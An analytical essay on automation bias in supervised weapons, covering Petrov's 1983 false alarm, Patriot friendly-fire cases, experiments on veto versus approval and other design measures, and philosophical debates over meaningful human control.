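Stanislav Petrov is the standard example of someone who was right to distrust a machine. He was a Soviet officer on duty at an early-warning centre on 26 September 1983. Three weeks earlier, Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and the country was on alert for American retaliation, as Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None*. Just after midnight, a satellite system called Oko reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more.

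Petrov could pass the warning up the chain of command as genuine or report it as false. He had only minutes, because a missile from the United States would take about half an hour to arrive and his superiors would need time to respond. Keating writes that Petrov decided not to alert his superiors, but by Petrov's own account he called them and said the system had malfunctioned. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as missile launches. Petrov said he was reprimanded for not keeping his log properly.

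In later interviews he gave several reasons for his decision. He expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. He knew that Oko was new and did not fully trust it. Ground-based radars, which worked independently of the satellites, showed nothing, although they couldn't have seen a missile until later in its flight. He was also an engineer who knew the system well. He still wasn't certain, and put the odds that the attack was real at about even.

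The Patriot crew in Kuwait had almost none of these advantages. They had learned in training to trust the system, their link to other units was poor, and a single missile aimed at their radar was the sort of attack they had prepared for. They also had to worry about surviving the next minute. Petrov's courage mattered, but he also had a reason to doubt the warning that was independent of the machine.

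### Approval and veto

A stop control gives its operator a veto, but most of these cases involved approval.

| Case | What happened if nobody acted | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Probably no attack | Inquiry describes a crew launch, but a press account says automatic mode |
| F-16, 2003 | Possibly an attack | Unconfirmed press report of automatic mode |
| F/A-18, 2003 | No attack while launchers were on standby, then an attack unless someone aborted it | Hawley's account, while Central Command describes an ordered launch |
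| Vincennes, 1988 | No attack | Official inquiry |
| Lavender, from 2023 | No attack | Unnamed officers, with the military disputing what the system did |
| Minab, 2026 | Presumably no attack | Approval process not public |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | No boarding until someone ordered it, then a boarding unless someone called it off | Unnamed sources |
| Petrov, 1983 | No confirmed warning from him | His own account and later histories |

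The three Patriot cases are the only ones that may have involved a weapon that would fire unless somebody stopped it, and the evidence for this is disputed or unconfirmed in each case. The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia apparently had no stop control. So there is very little direct historical evidence about how crews use a veto.

Cases in which crews had to approve an attack are still relevant, because a crew that approves a wrong attack would probably also let one proceed, which takes less effort and feels less like a decision. But the outcomes might have differed if the crews had only had a veto. On the Vincennes, an officer who hesitated to give approval would have saved the airliner. With a weapon that fires unless someone stops it, the same hesitation would have let the missile go.

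### Why famous failures don't give a catch rate

Investigators study disasters, and most errors that crews catch leave no public record. Suppose the Patriot system displayed ten friendly aircraft as missiles in 2003 and crews stopped eight of the attacks. They would have caught 80 per cent of the errors. If it displayed only two and crews stopped neither attack, they would have caught none. Either way, investigators would have two shootdowns to study.

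Close calls certainly outnumbered shootdowns. Trench Art cites the military historian Benjamin Lambeth, who found that more than a few allied pilots had to manoeuvre or make frantic radio calls after a Patriot radar locked on to them. Nobody has published how many of these encounters ended because a Patriot crew recognised the mistake. A radar lock also doesn't prove that the system had labelled the aircraft as hostile.

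Petrov's success became famous because the stakes were enormous and his guess was right. His story can't show how often officers in his position would make the same decision, or how often they would dismiss a real attack.

The cases also leave out errors that nothing prompts a crew to override. In 1991 a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers. According to *Machine Failing*, a timing error had built up while the computer ran for a long period, and the system tracked incoming missiles less precisely. A stop control could not have helped, because the weapon failed to fire.

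In an exercise, the military can count the aircraft that crews spared as well as those they attacked. UPI describes a 1988 exercise, Green Flag, in which friendly jets strayed into zones defended by Patriot batteries. The batteries "fired" on the jets 50 per cent of the time when radio and IFF signals were jammed, and 6 per cent of the time when IFF was working again. But these figures combine the machine's errors with the crew's. To calculate how often crews caught the machine's errors, the military would also need to know how many of the jets Patriot had labelled as hostile before the crews decided whether to fire.

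## Which design measures reduce over-reliance, and by how much?

Several design measures have reduced over-reliance in cockpits and online tasks, but they usually take more time or effort. No experiment has shown that a design measure eliminates automation bias, and very few have tested one on people with military experience. Limits on the weapon itself reduce the number of wrong attacks that can happen, without changing the operator's bias.

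### Requiring approval instead of allowing a veto

The simplest change is to require the operator to approve each attack, so that a distracted operator no longer lets attacks through by doing nothing. Engineers call this management by consent, as opposed to management by exception, in which the weapon attacks unless the operator vetoes it.

Suppose a weapon proposes ten wrong attacks, and the operator never gets to four of them and catches three of the other six. Seven attacks go ahead if the operator has to veto them, but only the three that the operator misjudged do if each attack needs approval. But if the constant requests for approval lead the operator to approve everything without looking, all ten go ahead.

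Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, ran the closest test on simulated weapons. Twelve people with drone, military or flying experience each supervised four drones attacking enemy air defences. In three of the four groups, participants armed and fired the weapons themselves. In the fourth, the software did both, and a box appeared up to 30 seconds beforehand so that the participant could veto the action. Messages during the mission cancelled some targets, and the researchers counted how often a drone destroyed a cancelled target.

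This happened eight times, seven of them in the busier of two sessions. Each participant had about three chances to make the error in the busy session and two in the quiet one, so the error rates were roughly 19 and 4 per cent. Workload made a statistically significant difference but the type of automation did not (p = 0.878), according to the technical report on the same experiment, *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005). If the type of automation had no effect, chance alone would produce differences at least as large as those observed about 88 per cent of the time. With three people in each group, the experiment could have detected only a very large effect.

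Cummings and Mitchell suspect automation bias in the veto group, which destroyed more cancelled targets than two of the other groups. But the people with the most basic display also did badly, even though no software fired for them. They may have missed or forgotten the cancellation message, which could also happen to an operator who approves attacks.

Requiring a person's approval to fire causes delays, because the drone has to circle until that person is free. The veto group's drones spent the least time waiting for attention. One overloaded participant left a drone at a target for nearly five minutes before noticing that it had stopped following its plan. Cummings and Mitchell nevertheless doubt that a veto is suitable for releasing weapons, because a wrong attack has such serious consequences, and would sooner use it for missions such as reconnaissance. Their caution is reasonable given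 the stakes, but they recorded too few errors to settle whether a veto is suitable for weapons.

Earlier experiments by Ruff and colleagues, which Cummings and Mitchell summarise, were also inconclusive. People supervised up to four simulated drones. Requiring their approval produced the best performance and awareness in one study, but the next study found no difference.

Requiring a person to approve a machine's actions can fail as a safeguard even when the person takes the task seriously. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descents while air traffic control sent them new instructions. Each descent contained a conflict, either within the instructions or in how the aircraft's automation would carry them out. The pilots could refuse the automation's proposed actions, but they often failed to detect the conflict,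 especially under time pressure. They were most likely to miss one when the automation did more than they expected. A weapon operator could make the same mistake by approving an attack on one vehicle without realising that the weapon would then attack the next.

Those pilots lacked information about what the automation would do. Boredom is a separate problem, and the better evidence for it comes from people who handle many requests, such as the doctors who dismiss most drug alerts. An operator might closely examine two attacks a day before approving them, but probably not two hundred.

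An operator with a veto who intervenes early has little evidence that anything is wrong, but waiting for more may leave too little time to intervene. *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods's experiment on air traffic control, calls this "the dilemma of management by exception". Requiring the operator's approval before each attack removes the dilemma when the attack can wait. It doesn't help a warship facing an incoming missile, which will arrive whether or not the operator has decided.

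### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

An operator who reads the label "missile launcher" before looking at the video will tend to look for a launcher. The screen could hide the label until the operator has recorded their own judgment. If the two differ, the operator has a reason to look again.

In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three designs meant to reduce over-reliance on AI. They asked 199 people online to choose ingredient substitutions that would reduce the carbohydrates in meals, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. One group had to decide before seeing the suggestion, another had to wait for it, and a third saw it only on request. Together, these groups relied on wrong suggestions significantly less than people who saw the suggestion straight away with an explanation, but they still relied on them too much. Participants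 gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and the designs helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't.

A crew under pressure might try to switch such a feature off. But radiologists have worked this way for years with some breast-screening software, reading the image themselves before they turn on the computer's marks.

Having operators judge before they see the machine's answer helps much less if they can no longer see the evidence when the machine disagrees. In Holbrook and colleagues' study, volunteers judged first, but most still gave in to the robot, largely because they could no longer see the picture. The video should therefore stay on screen until the operator makes a final decision.

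Judging first also takes time that many weapons don't allow. In the earlier example, the drone flying at 90 km/h left the operator 12 seconds for judgement, which might be enough to form a view and then compare it with the label. At 180 km/h, the operator had two seconds. Judging first suits decision-support systems better, because their users may have minutes or hours.

A law could also guarantee the operator time to decide. In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US policy group, urged Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not apply to time-critical defensive systems. Five seconds looks short, because with the delays assumed earlier, the operator would need three seconds to find the target and one to press the button, leaving one second to judge. The exemption would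 also exclude the air defences that most often rely on a veto.

### Showing confidence and reasons

If the screen shows the software's confidence level, the operator can focus on doubtful cases. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter tested this in 2006 on 30 instructor pilots, using a flight simulator with software that diagnosed ice on the aircraft and recommended a response. Pilots who saw a continually updated estimate of the software's confidence stalled significantly less often than those who knew only its overall reliability. They were also more likely to reverse a wrong response.

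Displaying the software's confidence works only if that confidence falls when the software is likely to be wrong. ARI points out that a targeting model trained in one environment can give confident wrong answers in another. The display would then reassure the operator when the model was wrong. Even accurate confidence scores may not improve decisions. In 2020 Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy found that the scores helped people judge when to trust an AI model but did not make their decisions more accurate.

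Busy operators may also misread uncertainty, or have no way of seeing it. One group in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment used software that highlighted periods when they would probably be overloaded and suggested schedule changes. Its predictions for the next five minutes were much more reliable than those for 10 to 15 minutes ahead, but the screen showed both the same way. Under pressure, participants treated them as equally likely. They spent so much effort rearranging the schedule that they had the lowest scores of any group in the busy session.

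Explanations have a weaker record than confidence scores. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, studied small unarmed drones that search for people. The drones act by themselves under a person's supervision, much like a weapon with a human on the loop. Participants watched roughly 90-second recordings of missions in which pop-ups explained why a drone had changed its behaviour. In one recording, a drone mistook an object on the ground for a person and began to track it. Five of the seven experts, who included licensed pilots and drone developers, believed a person was there.

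Another 78 participants, online workers without drone experience, each watched one recording. Those who saw a drone make a mistake understood 23 per cent of the situation correctly, compared with 62.5 per cent for those who saw a drone respond correctly to mist.

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made automation bias worse. Their experiment can't show this, because every recording contained an explanation, leaving no recording without one for comparison. Poor visibility may also account for part of the result, since people who can't make out an object have little choice but to believe the label. Of the online workers' 15 comments about objects in the video being hard to recognise, 10 concerned the recording with the mistaken drone.

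They also compared short explanations with detailed ones, using recordings of two drones acting at once. With short explanations, 64 per cent of the online workers understood both drones' actions, compared with 48 per cent with detailed ones. About 16 people watched each recording, so the gap amounts to two or three people. The detailed version included still frames that the software had picked from the video so that people could check the drone's reasoning. A few participants looked at those frames instead of the live video, so they were not checking the software independently.

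One feature that did work well was a request for manual control that flashed on the screen when a drone detected its own mechanical failure. Six of the seven experts noticed it and said they would have taken over. A weapon could alert its operator in the same way if it lost a sensor, but not if it had assigned a wrong label with high confidence.

Larger studies support part of Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's conclusion. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. Romeo and Conti, in a 2025 review of research on automation bias, warn that complicated or misleading explanations can strengthen misplaced trust, particularly among less experienced users. Extra detail also made the used-car buyers described earlier agree more often with both good and bad advice.

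But explanations can reduce over-reliance if they make the machine's answer easy to check. In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues reported five experiments in which 731 people worked with an AI that solved mazes. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the route quicker to verify. If a weapon misidentified a ladder as a launch tube, an outline around the object might let the operator see the error within a second. Reading a paragraph about the model's reasoning would take longer than watching the video.

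### Training people to expect mistakes

Letting people see a machine fail reduces over-reliance more than telling them it can fail. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated process-control system with software that diagnosed faults. Participants who saw wrong diagnoses during training later checked the software's advice more thoroughly than those who had only been told it could be wrong, though some complacency remained.

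In a flight simulation study published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues taught participants about automation bias. This reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. Similar training might therefore help a weapon crew question a wrong label, but not help them notice an airliner that the system had failed to report.

The West Point results fit the idea that training helps, although Kahn and colleagues could not prove that it caused the cadets' better performance. Training also goes out of date. Puscas notes that operators need extra training on systems that keep learning after delivery, because they have to keep revising their understanding of how the system behaves. A crew that has learned its weapon's typical mistakes may not recognise the ones it makes after a software update.

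Seeing a machine fail can also cause algorithm aversion, and a crew that trains mostly on failures could begin to stop correct attacks. Instructors should therefore include many cases in which the weapon is right and the crew has to let it fire.

### Planting errors during duty

Training fades over months in which nothing goes wrong. Airports counter this by adding fake weapons to the X-ray images of real bags and telling screeners afterwards whether they caught them. This keeps screeners used to finding threats. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2007 that brief bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped volunteers keep finding targets when targets became rare again.

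A weapon could show its crew planted false proposals in the same way, with software blocking any real attack on them. This would also help measure the catch rate. With 20 planted errors per 1,000 proposals, the army would collect the 80 errors needed for a reasonably precise estimate in about 4,000 proposals instead of 80,000. The estimate would still be misleading if the planted errors were easier to recognise than real ones.

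When errors are planted as tests, the crew may mistake a real threat for one. An airport screener who suspects a test can still stop the bag with little harm, but an air-defence operator who wrongly stops an engagement may let a missile through. Planted errors also take up attention, so they should be used in quiet periods. This seriously limits the measure, because crews are likely to miss most errors during heavy attacks.

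### Limiting the operator's workload

A cap on the number of weapons per person leaves more time for each decision. A common formula for the largest number one person can handle is

N = A/B + 1

where A is how long each weapon can run without attention and B is how long it needs attention. In the earlier example, each drone selected a target every two minutes and took eight seconds to review. That gives 112/8 + 1, or 15 drones.

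The formula assumes that the operator notices immediately when a drone needs attention. If noticing takes five seconds on average, B rises to 13 seconds and the limit falls by 36 per cent, to between nine and ten drones. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* gives the same percentage for the effect of lost awareness in a simulated system with a veto. In other versions of the simulation, predicted capacity fell by up to 67 per cent once the model included all the delays.

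In these models, a late response only loses time, because the drone waits for the operator. If a weapon attacks by default, the operator could lose the chance to stop it in the same five seconds. The safe limit for armed drones that attack unless vetoed is therefore lower than the one the formula gives.

In the strike-drone experiment, 63 per cent of all waiting time in the quiet session and 72 per cent in the busy one arose because participants had not noticed that a drone needed them. Mitchell and colleagues infer a firm upper limit on how many vehicles anyone can supervise, however good the automation. Some participants set a limit for themselves. One attended to two drones at a time and missed three targets, while another tried to manage all four, missed six and sent a drone through a defended area. Capping the number of vehicles per operator means an army needs more operators, and saving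 operators is one of the main reasons for buying autonomous weapons.

Shorter shifts address the decline in attention over a long watch. In Mackworth's clock-watching experiments, people who alternated half-hour watches with half-hour rests largely avoided the decline. European Union rules normally limit airport staff to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray screening, followed by at least 10 minutes of other work. A weapon crew that rotated this often would have many handovers, and each new operator would need time to learn what was on the screen.

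### Second reviewers and blame

Adding a second reviewer did not reduce over-reliance in flight simulations by Skitka, Mosier and colleagues. Pairs were just as likely as individuals to follow wrong advice and to miss events that the automation did not report. Two reviewers who each catch 30 per cent of wrong proposals would together catch 51 per cent if they worked independently, but two people looking at the same label on the same screen are not independent. Each may also assume that the other is checking.

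A second reviewer is likely to help more if they see the video without the label and don't know the first person's verdict. Giving them data from a different sensor would be better still, since the Patriot batteries in 2003 used the same type of radar to confirm each other's false missile. A second review takes time as well as staff, and the army has to decide what happens when the reviewers disagree. If either reviewer can stop an attack, the false-stop rate rises too.

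Whether someone presses the button may also depend on what they will be held accountable for. In another experiment from 2000, by Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick, students who were told they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation-bias errors. A navy that judges crews mainly on reaction speed can't expect the same benefit.

Protecting operators who wrongly stop an attack would reduce the pressure on them to let the weapon fire. Civil aviation offers a partial model, in which American pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential NASA scheme can usually avoid a penalty. But that scheme encourages people to report errors after a flight, not to halt a weapon within four seconds. The US Army disciplined nobody for shooting down the British Tornado, and a crew should be able to expect the same leniency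 if it holds fire on what turns out to be a missile. The protection would need to exclude recklessness so that operators couldn't avoid every hard decision by pressing stop.

### Limits that need no one to react

An army can also restrict the weapon before switching it on. Puscas cites a summary by the chair of the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons that lists limits on tasks, target profiles, operating time and movement. A cap on the number of attacks is a similar limit.

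Suppose a supervised weapon proposes 20 attacks an hour for six hours, 5 per cent of the proposals are wrong, and the crew catches 30 per cent of the errors. Half of the wrong proposals involve vehicles on one road that has no real targets. The commander can limit the weapon to two hours, exclude the road, or do both.

| | Correct proposals | Wrong proposals | Catch rate | Wrong attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
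| No limits | 114 | 6 | 30% | 4.2 |
| No limits, better crew | 114 | 6 | 60% | 2.4 |
| Two hours | 38 | 2 | 30% | 1.4 |
| Two hours, road excluded | 38 | 1 | 30% | 0.7 |
| Two hours, road excluded, nobody watching | 38 | 1 | 0% | 1.0 |

With both limits, an unwatched weapon carries out fewer wrong attacks than an unlimited weapon whose crew is twice as good at catching errors as the original crew. The limits work even when the operator is asleep, cut off by jamming or convinced that the machine is right. They do not improve the operator's judgement, so the operator still catches 30 per cent of errors and may catch a smaller share as errors become rarer.

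As the second column shows, the two-hour limit removes two-thirds of the correct attacks along with the wrong ones. If the commander renews it twice without thinking, all the wrong attacks return except those on the road, and the over-reliance has only moved from the operator to the commander. Excluding the road prevents no correct attacks in this example, but a real enemy would soon start parking launchers there.

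A cap on the number of attacks matters most when the software fails completely. If a new type of decoy caused the software to mislabel every object, a weapon without a cap could make 20 wrong attacks an hour until someone noticed. A weapon with a cap of five would stop after the fifth attack and wait for a person. An enemy could exploit the cap by sending five cheap drones ahead of a missile, so a cap suits weapons that hunt for targets better than those that defend a ship.

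Limits on target type are strongest when they depend on something the weapon can measure directly. A ship's air defence that could fire only at objects faster than any airliner could not shoot down an airliner it had mislabelled as a missile, as long as it measured the speed correctly. It also could not fire at slow cruise missiles and drones. A limit that depends on image recognition is weaker, because software that mistakes an ambulance for a launcher will also classify the ambulance as a permitted target.

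The limits have to be sensible. The Zaporizhzhia drone's software restricted it to certain kinds of object, apparently including propane tanks, but no such restriction could have kept it from hitting an apartment building on the way. An area limit can also fail if an enemy falsifies satellite signals and makes the weapon miscalculate its position. Like these limits, a safe default for when contact is lost doesn't rely on a person reacting in time.

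### Which measures researchers have tested on weapon operators

Only the comparison of a veto with manual firing used a task close to a weapon crew's work, and its 12 participants were students, trainee officers and serving military personnel. For the other measures, armies have to rely on civilian research.

| Measure | Where the main evidence comes from |
|---|---|
| Approval instead of a veto | Simulated drones, airline pilots |
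| Judging first | Online food choices |
| Showing confidence | Instructor pilots in a simulator |
| Showing reasons | Online tasks, recordings of unarmed drones |
| Exposure to failures | Simulated process control |
| Planted errors | Visual search experiments, airport screening |
| Caps on weapons per person | Simulated strike drones, mathematical models |
| Rotation | Laboratory watchkeeping |
| Second reviewer | Flight simulators |
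| Protection for wrong stops | No direct test, only related work on accountability |

The results from pilots probably transfer best to weapon crews, since pilots are trained professionals who work with reliable automation under time pressure. The food-choice experiment is a much weaker guide, because its participants risked nothing by rejecting good advice. An army could get much of the missing evidence by randomly assigning serving crews to different versions of the same simulator and planting the same errors in each. Limits on area, duration and number of attacks need such trials less, because their effect doesn't depend on who is watching the screen.

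## What makes human control of a weapon meaningful?

Philosophers and lawyers largely agree that the power to stop a weapon is not enough for meaningful control, but not on what else is required. Four conditions recur in their work. The person must know enough about the target and its surroundings, have time to think, and be able to make the weapon respond to human reasons. It must also be possible to fairly hold someone responsible for the result.

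### Testing a stop control against the conditions

Noel Sharkey chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, whose 2014 standards Horowitz and Scharre criticised. In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, he asks for "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area" when an attack begins, and the ability to notice any changes since it was planned. He gives the example of a man firing a rifle, who looks like a fighter until someone looks around and sees the wolf hunting his goats. A stop control lets the operator halt the attack, but if the camera shows only the man, the operator will see no reason to use it.

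No commander has ever had full awareness, so a more realistic standard would require the operator to have enough information to recognise the mistakes the weapon is likely to make. A stop control can meet that standard if the operator sees evidence about the target other than the label the weapon has given it.

Sharkey's argument about time relies on psychologists' distinction between fast, automatic thinking, which is enough for riding a bicycle, and slower deliberation, which stress and hurry easily disrupt. People thinking automatically resolve ambiguities without noticing them. Someone who glimpses people loading farm tools onto a truck, for example, may be certain that the tools were rifles. An operator with two seconds to press a button can only think automatically, whereas one who watches a loitering munition circle for several minutes can deliberate. Whether a stop button provides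 meaningful control therefore depends partly on how long the operator has to decide.

The condition about human reasons comes from the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, whose 2018 account Wood (2026) quotes and disputes. Their condition, which they call "tracking", requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. A family walking up to a vehicle that a drone is about to hit is a reason to stop. The drone's software doesn't have to understand that reason if an operator sees the family and presses the button, because the drone and the operator together have then responded to it. Automation bias can prevent that response even when the family is on the screen and the button works.

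Their other condition, "tracing", requires that at least one person connected with the system's actions has a proper moral understanding of them. With a stop control, there is always an operator to identify, but that person may have understood very little. The Patriot crews' training, for example, had not covered the system's known tendency to misclassify aircraft. In such a case, investigators would have to look for that understanding among the people who tested or deployed the weapon.

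In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), the lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini turn similar demands into three jobs for the human. They say that a person must act as a fail-safe who catches the machine's errors, be someone a court can hold criminally responsible, and ensure that no machine makes decisions about human life.

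Advocates of a human fail-safe want one even for a weapon that makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do, because it makes different ones. Researchers have deliberately caused image-recognition systems to misidentify school buses as ostriches and turtles as rifles. Almost anyone who looked at the picture would catch such an error.

Engineers design a stop control as a fail-safe, and the catch rate measures how well it does that job. Ensuring that people make the life-and-death decisions is harder. An operator who studies a target and lets the attack proceed has made a decision, but if the operator never gets to the target, the weapon attacks without anyone having decided. The records of the two attacks will be identical unless the army also logs where operators looked.

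### Is a veto enough for defending a ship?

Amoroso and Tamburrini reject any single standard for all weapons. They would base the required level of control on what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works. Under one of their sample rules, a person with a veto is enough if the weapon only defends against objects and its surroundings are sufficiently orderly.

This argument is strong for weapons such as Phalanx, the gun that protects American warships, and Israel's Iron Dome. They are built to destroy incoming shells and missiles, so in normal use nobody has to decide whether a person should die. If a crew had to approve each shot, it would often be too slow, and people on the ship or in the city would die. Amoroso and Tamburrini add that nobody has challenged Iron Dome's autonomy in international talks.

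Amoroso and Tamburrini permit control by veto in fast defensive tasks. Patriot is a counterexample, since it was defending against missiles when it shot down two friendly aircraft. A weapon meant to attack only objects does so only if it labels its targets correctly, and the operator has to check those labels. Amoroso and Tamburrini themselves say that automation bias gets worse when a person's only role is to override decisions the machine has already made, so the operator is least likely to use a veto well in these tasks.

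They could answer that the airspace over Iraq and Kuwait, crowded with friendly aircraft, was not orderly enough for their rule, and that the rule better suits a gun that can fire only at objects faster than any airliner, over an empty stretch of sea. This answers the objection, but the minimum target speed and the empty sea then provide most of the protection, and the veto is a backup, much like the emergency stop on a factory press.

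### Sharkey's five levels

Sharkey doesn't accept a time-limited veto at all. He ranks human control in five levels, which Amoroso and Tamburrini later adopted with small changes.

| Level | Who does what | Sharkey | Amoroso and Tamburrini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal | Required by default |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a person chooses | Acceptable if the person really deliberates | Required by default |
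| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve | Unacceptable | Possible exception for targets that people chose during planning, or for places without civilians |
| 4 | A program selects a target and a person has limited time to veto | Unacceptable | Possible exception, but only for defence against objects |
| 5 | A program selects a target and attacks without a person | Unacceptable | Unacceptable unless the area and time are extremely narrow |

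In Amoroso and Tamburrini's version of level 4, the person supervises the attack and can abort it, and they don't mention a time limit. They would allow any of the exceptions only if states agreed to it.

Sharkey argues that a short veto period does not encourage the operator to check the target and makes no allowance for doubt. He adds that it undermines the presumptions that protect civilians under the laws of war. An attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must presume that they are. A weapon with a human on the loop reverses this in practice, because the attack goes ahead if the operator is still in doubt when the time runs out.

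He also rejects having a person approve a target that the machine has selected, so his objection is not only to short deadlines or to what happens when nobody acts. He cites Cummings's work on Tomahawk missiles, in which people made less accurate decisions when the computer's recommendation was wrong. He also worries about target lists ranked by software, because a hurried operator may take the top one.

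His main historical example is weaker than he suggests. He blames the Patriot shootdowns of the Tornado and the F/A-18 on the demands of a fast veto, but official accounts suggest that people approved or ordered both launches. If so, the shootdowns support his case against approval but show little about vetoes.

Applied strictly, Sharkey's levels would also ban the defences that protect ships from missiles. No crew can pick from a list of targets and deliberate while a missile is seconds away. Amoroso and Tamburrini make this complaint about all standards that rule out autonomy altogether. A defender of Sharkey could exempt weapons that fire at munitions, because the presumption about civilians protects people, not munitions. His objection to the short veto would still hold wherever a target may be a person or have people inside it, including for air defences in places where an airliner might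 pass.

Sharkey's rejection of approval is harder to defend. An operator might watch live video of a vehicle for a minute, record a judgement before seeing the machine's label, and then refuse or approve the attack. That operator has deliberated, even though software picked the vehicle. Yet Sharkey's scheme ranks this below choosing from a list, which an operator could do in five seconds without deliberating. The time and independent evidence available to the operator seem to matter more than how many targets the machine offers.

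### Control before the attack

Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* argues that this debate pays too much attention to the operator. It divides control among developers, commanders and operators. Developers choose the training data and design the operator's screen. If the data are unrepresentative, the weapon will keep misidentifying certain targets, whoever is watching. Commanders decide whether to use the weapon, and where, against what and for how long. Operators, who in some ways have the least control of the three, guide the weapon, observe it and end attacks, often at speeds or over periods that people handle badly.

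DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, argues in *The End of the Loop* that the US Defense Department should stop asking whether a human is in or on the loop, because the answer depends on where one draws the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the loop covers driving the car, but on the loop if it covers only keeping a distance from the car ahead. The same problem arises with the uncrewed aircraft that the US Air Force is developing to fly alongside fighters. A pilot will "call plays" for them, and it is unclear whether that puts the pilot in the loop of an attack that follows.

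He also objects that the loop sets no minimum quality for human involvement and encourages policymakers to add a human at the end without examining earlier decisions. He would replace it with a standard of meaningful human control over targeting, established in several ways and at several stages.

The evidence on automation bias favours this view. If operators miss many errors however well they are trained, an army may prevent more errors through better data and tighter limits. But this argument can be taken too far, because a developer working years earlier or a commander planning hours earlier cannot see the family that has just walked up to the vehicle. Amoroso and Tamburrini make this criticism of an approach that the Dutch government has advocated, which places human control in the planning of an attack. They say this approach separates a state's duty to protect civilians from its ability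 to influence events once the weapon is active.

Spreading control over many people can also leave nobody responsible. Amoroso and Tamburrini expect that, after a wrongful attack, the manufacturer, the programmers, the officials who reviewed the weapon and the people overseeing it could each plead that they had only a limited role.

Just Security argues that governments must specify who makes each judgement, and when. That deals reasonably well with the worry about responsibility, provided the army writes the assignments down before anything goes wrong. Just Security also keeps the operator as the final safeguard, conceding that earlier control doesn't make the operator unnecessary. The operator may have less influence overall than the designer, but is the only one of the three who can respond to something new.

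### Control with nobody watching

Wood, a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, argues that people can meaningfully control a weapon that nobody can stop after launch. His example is an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. A commander who knows this can keep it away from building sites and farms, or launch it at night when farmers are at home. The weapon then carries out the commander's intention, just as a thermostat carries out the intention of someone who sets a temperature and leaves the room.

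Wood uses the example of a thermostat to argue, against Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, that a weapon doesn't have to track moral reasons to be under human control. Suppose a colleague with a medical condition is coming to visit the thermostat's owner and will fall ill in a cold room. The thermostat has no information about the colleague and lowers the temperature. Wood says the owner still controlled the thermostat and simply forgot about the colleague. Similarly, a person who fires a rifle blindly into the air controls the rifle but uses it with criminal negligence.

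He adds, much as Horowitz and Scharre do, that requiring direct control over every attack would rule out too much, including long-range artillery and fire-and-forget missiles.

The comparison with artillery works best when little can change between the decision and the impact. A shell lands within minutes at a place somebody chose. Israel's Harpy NG, a loitering munition that attacks radars, can search an area for up to nine hours, according to Amoroso and Tamburrini. During that time, an enemy may move a mobile radar next to a school. Suppose civilians have a 2 per cent chance of arriving near a particular radar in each hour. If the weapon strikes within ten minutes, the chance that they are there is about 0.3 per cent. If it strikes after nine hours, the commander's information is nine hours old and the chance has risen to about 17 per cent (1 − 0.98⁹).

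The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich offers a more exact test, which Amoroso and Tamburrini apply to commanders. A commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and if the outcome would not occur without that order. To know they have this control, commanders must be confident that the battlefield resembles their picture of it. They may well have that confidence in a desert an hour after a reconnaissance flight, but they can't have it in a city full of moving vehicles and other machines.

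Wood accepts that precautions must increase with the time and distance between launch and impact. He also excludes weapons that keep learning after launch and assumes that the people using a weapon act in good faith. With these restrictions, his position is quite close to that of Amoroso and Tamburrini, who allow a weapon to operate unsupervised if its area and time of operation are so limited that people have in effect made the targeting decision.

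Amoroso and Tamburrini still disagree with Wood about Brimstone, a British missile that can search for targets inside a box drawn by its operator. They report that an early version, which could work only in this way, did not satisfy the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. The Royal Air Force urgently asked for a version that let a person pick the target with a laser. Amoroso and Tamburrini take this as a sign that even limited autonomy in attack is controversial among the militaries that use it. Wood could reply that the air force did what he recommends, which is to recognise where a weapon is unsuitable and not use it there.

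### Removing the human for the sake of civilians

Kevin Jon Heller's *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* uses automation bias as an argument against human control. Heller, who teaches international law, says that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an imaginary soldier who sees clearly, reasons well and never panics. Real people do none of this reliably in combat. In a 1993 study that he cites, trained naval officers judged the threat from approaching aircraft in six simulated 18-minute scenarios. They neglected how common each kind of threat was and gave more weight to evidence that fitted their conclusion. Experienced officers showed the same biases as trainees.

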